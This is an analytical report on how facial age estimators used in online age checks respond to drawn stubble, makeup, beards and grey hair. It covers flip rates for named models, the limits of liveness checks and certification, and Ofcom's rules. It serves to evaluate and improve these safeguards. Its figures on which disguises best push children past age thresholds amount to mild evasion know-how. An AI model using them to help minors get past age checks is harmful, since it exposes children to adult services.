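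Facial hair is a harder case because it does depend on age. Suppose that 2% of the boys under 18 in a training collection have visible facial hair, compared with 50% of the men. The rest of one boy's face suggests an 80% chance that he is under 18, or odds of 4 to 1. Facial hair is 25 times as common among the men, so seeing it changes the odds to 4 to 25, and the chance that he is under 18 falls to 14%.

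That inference would be sound if the hair were real. Training tends to produce weights that have a similar effect, although the estimator doesn't calculate the odds explicitly. Few children in the training photographs have drawn-on stubble, so treating all stubble as real adds almost no error. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this weakness, because relying on facial hair improves the score if the test photographs also show it almost only on adults.

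The effect of makeup is less predictable. Foundation can cover wrinkles and age spots, which would lower the estimate for an older woman, while lipstick may be more common on adults than on children in the training photographs, which would raise the estimate for a girl. A developer can check the second possibility only if the training photographs are labelled for makeup. Clapes (2018) added such labels to APPA-REAL, a collection with both true ages and ages guessed by people, to analyse the bias that makeup and other attributes introduce.

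### Drawn stubble at a threshold of 13

Sarridis and colleagues used their digital overlays to test seven models on children's photographs from three collections, with an age threshold of 13. FairFace, MiVOLO and ViT-Age are networks trained to estimate age. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 are image-and-text models that other developers had adapted to sort faces into age groups. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures, and the researchers asked them for the person's age.

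Across all models and collections, stubble cut the true negative rate from 87.9% to 71.2%, so the share of children who passed rose from about 12% to 29%. The average flip rate ranged from 20.8% for stubble down to 2.5% for the moustache, but rates differed widely between models. Each figure in the table is an average over the three collections.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Children stopped before | Flip rate, stubble | Flip rate, lipstick | Flip rate, eye makeup |
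|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 3.4 years | 91.0% | 19.0% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| MiVOLO | 5.1 years | 83.2% | 55.0% | 10.9% | 15.2% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 years | 92.6% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 years | 82.2% | 16.2% | 28.0% | 4.2% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 years | 72.3% | 18.0% | 12.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 years | 95.5% | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 years | 98.9% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

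ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 have almost the same mean absolute error, but stubble flipped nearly eight times as many results for ViT-Age. Two products with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much drawing on a face changes their results. A buyer also can't assume that a product that resists stubble will resist lipstick. Stubble affected SigLIP2 less than the average model, but lipstick affected it far more than it affected any other model.

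MiVOLO accounts for much of the overall stubble result. Without it, the average flip rate would be about 15%. Its highest flip rate, 61.4%, is on photographs of children aged 3 to 9, all at least three years under the threshold. Stubble raised its age estimates for these children by an average of 8.6 years. MiVOLO normally uses images of both the body and the face, but the collections contain only cropped faces, so it might do better with body images as well.

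LLaVA-1.6 was the steadiest model. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that its training data or design may explain this, but they tested neither. Part of the reason may be that its estimates started further below 13. In UTKFace, the collection with exact ages, stubble still raised its estimates by 1.5 years on average, so its results might flip more often for children closer to the threshold.

### Are the flips more than noise?

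Both versions of each image in the overlay study come from the same picture, so differences between photographs can't explain the flips. But a model could still react erratically to any unfamiliar mark. The published rates help check this, because an erratic reaction should also cause some children who had passed to be stopped.

On the photographs of 3- to 9-year-olds, MiVOLO stopped 77.3% of the children before the change. If 61.4% of those then passed, the share still stopped would be

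77.3% × (1 − 0.614) = 29.8%

The true negative rate after the change is also 29.8%, so almost no results changed in the other direction. The stubble raised this model's estimates, as expected if it had learned to treat facial hair as evidence of age. The moustache overlay, a smaller dark mark, flipped only 1.5% of the same model's results, so the model evidently does not react to every dark mark in the same way.

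The evidence for MetaCLIP2 is less clear. With stubble added, the model passed 23.6% of the UTKFace children it had previously stopped, but by the same calculation it also stopped about 11% of those it had wrongly passed. Eye makeup flipped some results, but it raised the model's true negative rate and lowered its average age estimate by 1.2 years. Some of the model's flips may therefore reflect instability rather than a consistent link between makeup and adulthood.

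An overlaid moustache had almost no effect on average. A generated moustache had a flip rate of 15.7% and added 2.3 years to the estimated age, while a generated beard added 6.5 years. A moustache drawn with an eyebrow pencil, like the British boy's, may look more like the crude overlay than like generated hair, so neither test's flip rate is a good estimate of how often a pencil works.

### Differences between groups of children

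The next table gives the flip rates for the children aged 3 to 9, averaged over the seven models and split by the sex and ethnic labels in the collection.

| Group | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 19.2% | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| Boys | 17.9% | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Indian | 24.0% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Black | 23.7% | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Latino | 17.9% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
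| White | 17.7% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| East Asian | 13.9% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

Sarridis and colleagues write that every change affected girls more than boys. The girls' rates are all higher, but the gap for the moustache is only 0.1 percentage points (2.0% against 1.9%), and they give no confidence intervals for the groups. Judging from the intervals for the whole collection, the test had about 1,300 children, or some 650 of each sex. The 1.3-point gap for stubble could easily be chance with groups of that size. The gap for eye makeup is more convincing, because the girls' rate is twice the boys'.

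Stubble flipped the result for at least as many girls as boys. Facial hair might affect a model's estimate less on a 16-year-old girl. Boys' and girls' faces are much more alike at ages 3 to 9, so these results are weak evidence about teenagers of either sex.

If the seven ethnic groups were equal in size, each would have fewer than 200 children. Groups of that size are large enough to take the difference between the Indian and East Asian groups seriously, but not to rank the Indian group above the Black group. Sarridis and colleagues describe Indian, Black and Middle Eastern children as consistently the most affected, although white children had a slightly higher rate than Indian children for lipstick.

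The cause of the differences is unknown. The training photographs might contain more bearded men from some groups than from others, which would make the shortcut stronger for those groups. The contrast between overlay and skin may also matter. The models may also have already estimated some groups of children as older, so that a smaller increase took them over 13. Publishing the average shift in years for each group, and the spread of first estimates, would help distinguish the last explanation from the others.

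### Beards, grey hair and wrinkles at a threshold of 18

Shen and colleagues tested how disguises affect age estimates at an adult threshold. They took 329 clear, frontal photographs of people aged 10 to 21 from eight public collections and used a commercial image editor to add a beard, grey hair, makeup or wrinkles. They tested five specialised age estimators and three general vision-language models on the pictures.

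The table gives the average attack conversion rate and age shift for the two kinds of model. The rate covers every face first estimated as under 18, including adults' faces.

| Change | Specialised: conversion rate | Specialised: mean shift | General: conversion rate | General: mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 57% | +4.3 years | 31% | +2.5 years |
| Grey hair | 20% | +0.9 years | 28% | +4.1 years |
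| Makeup | 39% | −0.3 years | 35% | +0.6 years |
| Wrinkles | 26% | +1.1 years | 26% | +2.0 years |
| All four | 72% | +7.6 years | 63% | +7.9 years |

The beard converted between 28% and 69% of faces, depending on the model. In one of the pictures chosen to illustrate the study, it raised MiVOLO's estimate for a 12-year-old from 13 to 33. But Shen and colleagues told the editor to add a full beard with some grey in it, so the result combines two signs of age. A full, greying beard is also a much bigger change than a teenager's stubble. They describe their disguises as invisible to a casual observer, but a casual observer would probably notice this beard on a 12-year-old.

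Grey hair influenced the general models more than the specialised ones. Shen and colleagues think the general models rely more on hair colour, while the specialised ones may rely mainly on the face. The crop could matter too, because an estimator that receives only the area from eyebrows to chin can't be affected by hair on the head. A tester should therefore check how much hair remains in the picture the estimator receives.

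All four changes together converted 59% to 83% of faces and added 7.7 years on average. That is close to the 7.2 years from adding up the average effects of the four separate changes, but the two figures differ much more for individual models. For Herosan, a specialised model, the separate effects add up to 5.7 years, but the combination added 11.8. For GPT-5-Nano, they add up to 11.2 years, but the combination added only 8.5, less than the 9.2 years from a beard and grey hair without the other two changes.

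This is hard to interpret because of how the researchers combined the edits. They made four separate edits of each photograph and merged the results pixel by pixel. Where two edits overlapped, they kept the one that came first in a fixed order: beard, grey hair, wrinkles, makeup. Much of the makeup may therefore have disappeared from the combined picture.

Teenagers aged 15 to 17 were the most vulnerable, but combining all four changes also converted many 13- and 14-year-olds. The editor failed to apply the full combination to 43 photographs, 81% of which showed minors, so its failures mostly removed minors from this test, as they had from the beard test.

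The conversion rates also leave out minors who were estimated to be adults before anyone had changed their appearance. The photographs show 168 minors, but DEX, an older specialised model, estimated only 57 of all 329 faces as under 18, so it caught at most 34% of the minors. An operator using DEX at this threshold would have a much bigger problem with undisguised teenagers than with disguised ones. MiVOLO put the most faces under 18, at 126, so it caught at most 75%.

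### How much of the makeup result is makeup?

The individual shifts give some idea of how much noise may contribute to makeup's 37% conversion rate and near-zero average shift. Shen and colleagues report that the estimate moved by no more than three years for 74% of model-face pairs, but rose by an average of 5.9 years for 11%. The initial estimates in this second group averaged 15.9 years, close to the threshold.

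If the 11% covers all the rises of more than three years, the remaining 15% of pairs must be falls of more than three years. Those falls would have to average roughly four years to bring the mean back to zero. Makeup would then have caused more large falls than large rises, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it simply raises teenagers' estimates slightly, enough to put them over the age threshold.

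A rough calculation suggests that random changes alone could produce roughly half of the measured crossings. Suppose the first estimates are spread evenly from 12 to 18, and each edit moves the estimate by a random amount that follows a bell curve centred on zero, with 74% of the changes within three years. About 18% of the faces would then cross to 18 or over, compared with the measured 37%. The real distribution may have been quite different, so this only suggests that noise could be a large part of the result.

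Without a neutral edit, one that adds nothing to the face, the closest substitute when testing the specialised models is the grey hair edit. Grey hair raised MiVOLO's average estimate by only 0.5 years and converted 13% of faces, while makeup lowered the average by 0.1 years and converted 35%. If the editor redrew the face as much for both edits, redrawing alone can't explain most of the makeup conversions.

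But the instructions differed, because the researchers told the editor to preserve the face for grey hair but not for makeup, where they asked for changes that add apparent age. The editor also produced pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which the researchers shrank to the size of the original, while the original photographs did not go through this process. A repeat of the study should send every photograph through the editor with an instruction to change nothing, and use that version as the starting point.

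The beard result is harder to dismiss because adding a beard raised the specialised models' average estimate by 4.3 years, far more than a random disturbance centred on zero could. A neutral edit would still help establish how much of the 57% conversion rate is due to the beard.

### Why the two studies' rates don't compare

Both studies tested MiVOLO. In the first, drawn stubble reversed between 42.5% and 61.4% of its correct results at a threshold of 13, depending on the photo collection. In the second, a generated beard changed the result for 52% of faces at a threshold of 18. The average shift in estimated age was 6.8 to 8.6 years in the first study but only 4.1 years in the second. The smaller shift produced a similar rate of changed results because the faces in the second study were closer to the threshold.

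The same increase in estimated age can move different shares of a group across a threshold. Suppose a change adds exactly four years to every estimate. If the estimates before the change are spread evenly from 5 to 13 and the threshold is 13, everyone estimated at 9 or above crosses it, which is half of the group. If they are spread evenly from 12 to 18 and the threshold is 18, two-thirds of the group crosses it.

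The adults in the conversion rate's denominator add to the difference because many of them will have first estimates just under 18, which a small change can raise to 18 or over.

Even the ranking of models in one study may not hold in another. MiVOLO was the most vulnerable to stubble in the first study, with an average flip rate more than twice that of the next model. In the second, it had the second-lowest conversion rate for beards among the five specialised models. The studies compared MiVOLO with different models and used different pictures of facial hair, so a buyer choosing between products should test them all on the same faces.

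### Earlier results with makeup

Researchers were studying makeup and age estimation long before online age checks became common, but mostly in adult women trying to look attractive or younger. *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms* (Chen, Dantcheva and Ross, 2014) used pictures of people wearing real makeup. One of its collections, taken from YouTube makeup tutorials, has four pictures each of 151 young women, two before they applied makeup and two after.

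The two bare-faced pictures provide the control that the 2026 studies lack. Chen and colleagues found that the estimates differed more between a bare and a made-up picture of the same woman than between two bare ones, so makeup had an effect beyond ordinary variation between pictures. They compared absolute differences, which don't show whether the women's estimated ages rose or fell.

Chen and colleagues did measure whether makeup raised or lowered the estimated age in a second collection, which had one picture before makeup and one after for each of 53 people. These people appeared to be over 30 and had used makeup partly to look younger. The software gave 57% of them a lower age after makeup, and 32% an age at least five years lower. The largest fall was 20 years, but some estimates rose. The paper reports that makeup lowered estimated ages by a statistically significant amount, although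 its printed hypothesis has the wrong sign, presumably by mistake.

In a third collection, of 51 women with digital makeup, lipstick changed the estimates less than eye makeup did. The overlay study found the reverse on average, though MiVOLO and ViT-Age also flipped more often with eye makeup than with lipstick. A cosmetic's effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

Shen and colleagues cite the 2014 study as finding that makeup increased the mean absolute error by up to 5.84 years, but that figure is the software's overall error on 10,000 ordinary photographs and involves no makeup comparison. The study's results also can't be carried over to current neural networks, because it used the 2013 toolkit OpenBR, which estimated age from hand-designed measures of texture and shape.

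Digital makeup can also lower age estimates for men. In *A Visual Representation for Editing Face Images* (2016), copying ordinary makeup onto photographs of men reduced the age predicted by a public website by 3.8 years. The method was meant to make faces more attractive, and makeup designed to add years might have raised the estimates.

Studies of human judges suggest that whether makeup makes a woman look older or younger depends on her age. PsyPost's *Facemasks and makeup result in overestimation of age of young adult women* cites findings that full makeup makes women of 40 and 50 look about 1.5 years younger but women of 20 look 1.4 years older. agediscrimination.info's *How makeup affects the perception of age* describes an experiment in which 44 young women made themselves up as if for a night out. Judges put their average age at 22.3 without makeup and 23.5 with it.

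One possible reason is that people associate makeup with adulthood, according to Scientific American's *Makeup Makes Older Faces Look Younger, and Younger Faces Look Older*. This resembles shortcut learning, and the human bias could enter the software directly if a developer trains an estimator on ages that people guessed from photographs. Any years the guessers added for makeup would then be included in the ages treated as correct. The effect may differ in size in software trained on true ages, or in 14-year-olds.

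The earliest hint about facial hair on real children comes from the 2020 study of Microsoft's Azure service. Anda and colleagues found that Azure's age errors tended to be larger when it detected facial hair, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6 at various ages from 5 to 12. The researchers attribute these detections to fake moustaches, fake beards and food around the mouth. Whether Azure overestimated or underestimated the children's ages is again unknown. The correlations are suggestive at best, because the same misreading of a photograph could have produced both the false beard and the wrong age. Lip makeup reached a mild correlation with error size only at age two.

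### The missing test on real faces

No published study appears to compare age estimates for the same minors with and without physically applied stubble or makeup. The closest material is the *AIM (Age Induced Makeup) Dataset* from Idiap, a Swiss research institute. It contains 456 short videos of 72 people, some of them wearing makeup of varying strength that professional artists applied to make them look old. Kotwal, Mostaani and Marcel (2019) used the dataset to study face recognition and reported that the makeup lowered the median matching score by 14%. They did not set out to measure estimated age.

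Running several estimators on these videos would take little work and would help show whether real makeup can raise age estimates as much as edited pictures suggest. A test on teenagers would still be needed, because professional ageing makeup is very different from the lipstick or pencilled moustache a teenager might use.

A physical test can start with few participants if the effect is as large as the worst digital result. If the true flip rate were 55%, MiVOLO's average for stubble, the chance of seeing no flips among ten correctly stopped children would be 0.45^10, or about 0.03%. Detecting a weaker effect, such as the moustache overlay's 2.5%, requires the larger groups discussed earlier.

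Wiping and rubbing can redden the skin, and a child may have a different expression after ten minutes in a makeup chair. To control for these effects, each participant should also have a sham application, in which the tester uses the same brush or sponge without any colour. Comparing the sham with the disguise isolates the effect of the colour, and comparing the sham with the first bare-faced scan shows whether the procedure itself affects the age estimate.

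The tester should add facial hair in steps, for example from a faint shadow to dense stubble, and test a moustache separately. If estimates rise steadily with density, the estimator is probably reacting to the hair. A sudden jump at one level, or a rise followed by a fall, would suggest that something else is involved, such as the phone smoothing away light stubble. For a few participants, the tester can also put a patch on the forehead that matches the facial hair in size and darkness. A similar rise in estimates would mean that the estimator reacts to marks in general rather than to facial hair specifically.

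16- and 17-year-old boys with real facial hair should take part both unshaven and shaven, if they are willing. Their results would show whether drawn hair has the same effect as real hair. The test should also include clean-shaven men just over the age limit, because an estimator that depends on beards may refuse them too often.

*Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a research roadmap, notes that changes such as makeup, hairstyles and facial hair are very often lifestyle choices rather than attacks. If a 15-year-old who wears lipstick every day passes an age check, the service has admitted a child, even though the child did not try to trick anyone. Participants who normally wear makeup should therefore complete one scan in their usual makeup, one bare-faced, and one in the standard makeup that everyone receives.

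The report should show results for participants who usually wear makeup separately. If their usual makeup takes many of them over the threshold, the error will occur in everyday use, and a warning against disguises won't prevent it. Asking everyone to remove their makeup before a scan might reduce the error but would inconvenience many adults. The bare-faced scans would show whether the request is worthwhile.

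## What liveness checks and certification cover

Roblox and the suppliers' trade association responded to reports of makeup and drawn-on facial hair by citing liveness checks. These checks stop many photos and screens, but an altered live face would pass even a perfect check, and the estimator would still have to judge its age. A buyer therefore needs to know what a certificate covers before treating it as evidence of how the estimator handles makeup, facial hair or grimaces.

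### Passive and active checks

A passive liveness check analyses the camera's picture or video without requiring the user to do anything. It looks for signs of a substituted face, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, fingers around a tablet or the fine pattern of a screen. An active check requires the user to blink, nod, turn their head or say a few words, and tests whether the face responds.

Yoti points out that active checks can be difficult for people with disabilities or people reading the instructions in a second language, and that some people feel self-conscious doing them in public. Passive checks avoid these problems but give the software less evidence. Some suppliers combine the two. The supplier Privately, whose age estimation software k-ID uses, told Biometric Update that it runs both kinds.

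| In front of the camera | Passive check | Active check |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | Often detects it | Detects it if the face has to move |
| Recorded video on a screen | Often detects the screen | Detects it if the recording shows the wrong movement |
| Game character on a screen | Often detects the screen | May miss it if the user controls the character |
| Flexible mask | Some products detect it | May miss it if the mask moves with the face |
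| Older friend or sibling | Correctly finds a live person | Correctly finds a live person |
| Child with makeup, stubble or a grimace | Correctly finds a live person | Correctly finds a live person |

Some devices have extra hardware, such as a depth sensor or near-infrared light, that can distinguish a flat screen from a head. A website that has to work with any webcam can't rely on this hardware, and the hardware would make no difference to the last two rows.

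### A correct liveness result with a wrong age

At the March 2026 workshop, according to Biometric Update, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics said that someone who applies makeup to look older is attacking the system but still presenting a live face. He said that liveness algorithms will inevitably fail in most age estimation scenarios. "Most" may be too strong, since children also try photos, but he is right about makeup. He added that someone trying to pass an age check only needs to look old enough, not like a particular person, which gives a child more options than a thief trying to unlock someone else's phone.

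Under the ISO/IEC 30107 standards, a presentation attack occurs when a person uses an object or their own features with the intention of interfering with the system's policy. Drawing on stubble to get into an adult site is therefore an attack, while wearing everyday lipstick is not. Software can't detect the person's reason for doing either.

In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020) argue that makeup alone must not count as an attack because so many people wear it daily. They studied people who use makeup to resemble someone else and deceive face recognition software. Their detector converts a trusted earlier photo and the new picture into 512 numbers each, subtracts one list from the other and classifies the differences. At the setting where both error rates are equal, it missed 0.7% of the attacks and rejected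 0.7% of the genuine users.

An age check usually has no trusted earlier photo. If it had one from an identity document, the document would also give a date of birth, leaving little need to estimate age. The task would probably also be harder, because a child with drawn stubble is the same person as in the earlier photo. In the face recognition test, the attacker and the person in the earlier photo were different people, which helps to explain why the lists differed.

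Rathgeb and colleagues expect that software given only the new picture will detect makeup regardless of its purpose. They cite a detector that Kotwal and colleagues built for makeup that imitates ageing. It also performed well on pictures of people wearing makeup to look attractive. An age check that rejected every face such a detector flagged would turn away many adult women.

The complete system admits an attempt only if it passes both the liveness check and the estimator:

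share admitted = share passed as live × share of those estimated at or above the threshold

Suppose underage users make 1,000 attempts with a photo of an adult. The liveness check misses 2% of the photos, and the estimator puts 95% of those at or above the threshold, so 19 attempts succeed. Another 1,000 attempts come from children with drawn-on stubble whom the system correctly stopped when they were bare-faced. The liveness check passes 98% of them and the estimator passes 20% of those, so 196 succeed. If the supplier halves the liveness check's miss rate for photos, successful photo attempts fall to about 10, while successful attempts with stubble stay at 196.

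### What an ISO/IEC 30107-3 test measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the standard on testing and reporting, defines two main error rates:

attack presentation classification error rate = attacks classified as genuine / all attacks of that type

bona fide presentation classification error rate = genuine users classified as attacks / all genuine users

"Bona fide" means that the person is using the camera as the operator intended. A bare-faced 15-year-old who tries to enter an adult site is a bona fide user. The liveness check should therefore pass him, and the age estimator should block him.

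The first rate is calculated separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. A product that misses none of 300 photos and 15 of 30 masks has missed half the masks but only 4.5% of all attacks. Neither rate means much alone, because a stricter setting catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine users.

iBeta, a testing laboratory, assesses products against this standard at different levels. Robin Tombs, the chief executive of Yoti, says that testing starts with photo attacks and that a product has to detect all of them to pass Level 1. A Level 1 pass is therefore good evidence that a product can recognise the kinds of photo that the laboratory showed it. It makes a story like the 13-year-old's about her mother's photo less likely, provided the service was running the certified version with the same settings.

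As with flip rates, zero failures in 150 independent attempts would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 2%. Perfect detection also doesn't show that a product is usable, since software that rejected everyone would detect every photo. A Level 1 pass doesn't show whether a product's age estimates are accurate, because the test checks whether the face is live. A product could pass even if its estimator added ten years to every child with a moustache.

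### NIST's test of passive detection

The best public figures come from a NIST evaluation that is separate from its age estimation test. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 prototype algorithms that 45 developers submitted in January and February 2023. The test used about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. It covered nine types of attack, but the report names only three, all of which several developers' software could detect well: photos on paper or a tablet, flexible silicone masks and protective face masks. NIST kept the others secret so that developers would not tune their software to them.

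All 82 algorithms checked for impersonation, in which someone tries to pass as another person, and 27 also checked for evasion, in which someone tries not to be recognised. Neither task quite matches an age check. A child might hold up an adult's photo, the same object an impersonator might use, or disguise their own face, which is closer to evasion.

For each type of attack, the table gives the share that the best algorithm missed when it rejected 1% of genuine pictures. The best algorithm varies from cell to cell, so no single product achieved all these results.

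| Attack, still pictures | Missed when looking for impersonation | Missed when looking for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or tablet, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in so that no edges show | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

Four algorithms detected all 1,417 pictures of photos when looking for impersonation. This supports the suppliers' claim that good liveness software stops ordinary photos. Error rates rose for all the algorithms, in some cases considerably, when the edges of the photo and the person's hands were out of view. This suggests some of the software was detecting the surroundings as much as the face.

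A stricter setting can wrongly reject many genuine pictures. To miss only 1% of undisclosed type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm for detecting impersonation would have had to reject 20% of genuine pictures, or 200,000 in a million genuine checks. Most algorithms did much worse, and Ngan and colleagues conclude that only a small percentage had notable detection ability.

Many algorithms made fewer errors with video than with a single still image, but the evaluation had only 54 videos of photos on screens and ten of silicone masks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Averaging the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion.

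The study is less useful for judging a complete age check. The people pictured had neutral expressions and were roughly centred, so the results can't show how often the software would reject a genuine user who is grimacing or moving. Ngan and colleagues did not test active checks, special hardware or injected video. Their figures describe prototypes from early 2023, and both products and attackers' tools may have changed since.

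A buyer may also see NIST's name used loosely. Yoti's website recommends "NIST Level 2" as a benchmark and describes it as testing with specialist attacks such as latex masks. Ngan and colleagues do not set levels or award passes. Anyone offered such a rating should ask which laboratory ran the test and request a copy of its report.

### What Ofcom requires

Britain's rules cover more than liveness. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance for Part 3 services* (2025), which covers services such as social media, lists facial age estimation among the methods that can be highly effective. The service must also meet four criteria: technical accuracy (results in a laboratory), robustness (results in real use), reliability (reproducible results from trustworthy evidence) and fairness (avoiding bias between groups).

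Ofcom expects services to test that their age checks are robust in a range of conditions, including poor lighting, blur, brightness, contrast and the user's position in the picture. It does not mention makeup, facial hair or expression, and it sets no maximum flip rate. Services must also act against workarounds that are easily accessible to children and that children might reasonably be expected to use. An eyebrow pencil seems to fit that description, especially after the press coverage of the moustache, but Ofcom's examples are photos of adults and other people's identity documents. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* places a similar duty on sites that publish their own pornography.

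Ofcom says that certification does not automatically make a service compliant, though it can help as evidence. When a supplier or laboratory has done the testing, the service still has to understand what the tester tested and how it measured the results.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) notes that four services described their own age estimation software as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This satisfies the reliability criterion only superficially. Deterministic software can repeat the same mistake every time, and its estimates can differ by years between two photographs of one person, as the estimates for Noah Kalina did. Ofcom's definition of reproducible results includes similar inputs as well as identical ones, so submitting a second photograph of the same face is a better test than resubmitting the first.

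For its 2026 report, Ofcom used its legal powers to question 32 services in December 2025, a sample it does not consider representative. Of the 29 that used facial age estimation, 25 mentioned liveness detection. Two more used video selfies, which Ofcom counts as a form of liveness detection, and the last two were considering adding liveness detection. Six services described tests in different lighting and six described tests with different cameras or image quality, while others relied on certificates or general statements. Ofcom concludes that most services had dealt with some obvious tricks, but that fewer could show systematic tests of how their systems perform in real use.

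Just under two-thirds of the services with facial age estimation used a challenge age. The most common was 21 and the highest was 25. NIST measured false positive rates at 25, so those rates would understate how many 17-year-olds pass the same algorithm on a service that uses 21.

### The fine against AVS Group

Ofcom has penalised a company for using an age check without liveness detection. *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance* (2025) covers 18 pornography sites, each of which had either no age check or one that was not highly effective between 25 July and at least 25 November 2025. AVS had introduced a check in which users uploaded a photo, but it did not establish that the person in the photo was present. Ofcom decided that this method could not be highly effective because a child could upload a picture of an adult.

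On 3 December 2025, Ofcom fined AVS £1 million for failing to keep children out and £50,000 for failing to answer a request for information. It also imposed daily penalties, which totalled £8,000 and £18,000. AVS later gave all 18 sites checks that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective, but by 9 March 2026 AVS had not paid the £1,050,000.

The case makes it risky for a British service to accept uploaded photos without a liveness check. It concerned a substituted face and a missing safeguard, so it does not settle how well a liveness check has to work or whether Ofcom would penalise a service whose estimator often passes children with drawn-on stubble.

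### International standards and the Australian trial

ISO/IEC 27566 is the international standard for age checks as a whole. Allgrove told the workshop that Part 1, the framework, had been published. He said Part 2, on technical approaches, and Part 3, on analysis and comparison, were still committee drafts. A supplier that claimed in March 2026 to meet "ISO/IEC 27566" could therefore have meant only the framework or an unfinished draft.

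The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body that also certifies products, ran Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested products in phases from February to June 2025, partly in schools. Biometric Update's *Increasing adoption forces facial age estimation to retread familiar debates* describes an analysis by The Guardian suggesting that the final report played down problems with facial age estimation. The trial found lower average accuracy for Indigenous Australians. They may also have been underrepresented in its "mystery shopper" exercise, which revealed high error rates. The certification scheme concluded that, despite some differences, age estimation did not appear to disadvantage any group.

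Taking part in the trial does not mean that a product has passed a test on live people who had altered their appearance. A supplier that cites the trial should be able to say which phase its product took part in, how old the participants were and whether any of them changed their appearance between scans.

No scheme appears to require a paired test of makeup, drawn facial hair or facial expressions yet. Ofcom comes closest with its list of lighting and image conditions. Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness* reports that Ofcom has left open the possibility of numerical performance thresholds in future. According to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom’s guidance on age checks for porn sites*, Yoti, itself a supplier, asked for clear statistical levels and compulsory audits, which would also help any supplier that expects to do well in them.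 POST lists, as a question for Parliament, whether independent audits should be compulsory and published.

### How far the suppliers are right

Suppliers have a good case on substituted faces. NIST's results show that the best passive software catches nearly all plain photos, and an active check or a depth sensor makes a photo even less likely to work. Biometric Update writes that liveness software can generally prevent tricks like the game character. But the character passed at Discord and Reddit, even though both asked for a movement, so the result depends on the product and how the service sets it up.

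Tombs also argues that the law requires social media companies to make reasonable efforts, not to be perfect, and that some 14- and 15-year-olds will inevitably get through. He is right that a single successful trick does not prove that a company has broken the law, and Ofcom too accepts that some children may find a way round a check. But a company can't judge whether its efforts are reasonable without knowing roughly how many children get through. A warning and occasional repeat checks might be enough if a pencil moustache works for 2% of the children a service would otherwise stop, but they would not be enough if it works for 40%.

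### Questions to ask about a certificate

A supplier with a sound certificate should be able to answer these questions from the laboratory's full report:

- Which software version, settings and devices did the laboratory test, and does the live service use the same ones?
- Did it test the liveness check alone, or the complete product up to the decision to admit or refuse the user?
- Which types of attack did it use, how many attempts and different people did each involve, and how many attempts succeeded?
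- What share of genuine users did the product reject at the same setting, including teenagers, people wearing makeup and people in dim light?
- How old were the participants, and what threshold or challenge age did the laboratory apply?
- Did it compare the same children with and without makeup, facial hair and changes of expression? If so, what were the flip rates, and how many results changed in a second bare-faced scan?
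- Which part of which standard does the certificate refer to, and was that part final at the time?
- Has the supplier changed the estimator or the liveness software since the test, and what would lead it to test again?

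## Reducing the failures and testing again

A team whose product fails these tests can start with remedies that don't change the estimator, such as asking for a better picture or limiting retries. These mostly reduce the variation between pictures. Stubble drawn on the face can raise the estimate in every picture, so correcting for it usually requires a more expensive remedy, such as retraining the estimator or sending more people to a second check.

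### Asking for a better picture

A capture filter measures head angle, brightness and sharpness before the software estimates an age, and prompts the user to take another picture if the first is unsuitable. This could prevent some errors caused by tilted heads and dark rooms, but no published study appears to measure how many wrong passes it prevents. Jumio's algorithm rejected 4.3% of NIST's border pictures and still made large errors on the rest. A filter would also accept a sharp, frontal picture of a child with drawn-on stubble.

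McIlroy-Young (2025), in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification*, argues that users who can't afford a better camera or better lighting will have the most trouble with age checks. This position paper draws on face recognition and remote exam supervision and includes no measurements from age checks. The prediction is still plausible, because someone with an old phone and one weak lamp will probably fail the second attempt for the same reason as the first. So will someone who can't hold their head upright or keep a phone steady.

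The filter should give a specific instruction, such as to face a lamp, and offer a different kind of check after two rejections. The team should record rejections by phone model, skin tone and disability, because a low overall rate can hide a group that the filter rejects most of the time.

### Combining frames and attempts

Averaging the estimates from several frames removes variation that differs from frame to frame, but leaves whatever the whole clip has in common:

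standard deviation of the average = √(s² + f²/n)

Suppose the variation shared by all frames of a clip has a standard deviation of 1.2 years, and the independent variation of each frame has a standard deviation of 0.9 years. An estimate from a single frame then has a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and the average of 30 frames has one of 1.2. For a 16-year-old whose estimates centre on 16, averaging cuts the chance of passing a threshold of 18 from 9% to 5%.

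If drawn stubble adds 2.9 years to every frame, the estimates centre on 18.9. Averaging then raises the chance of passing from 73% to 77%, because it makes the estimate vary less without removing the added years. Hanaoka and colleagues leave for future work whether video gives more accurate estimates than still photographs.

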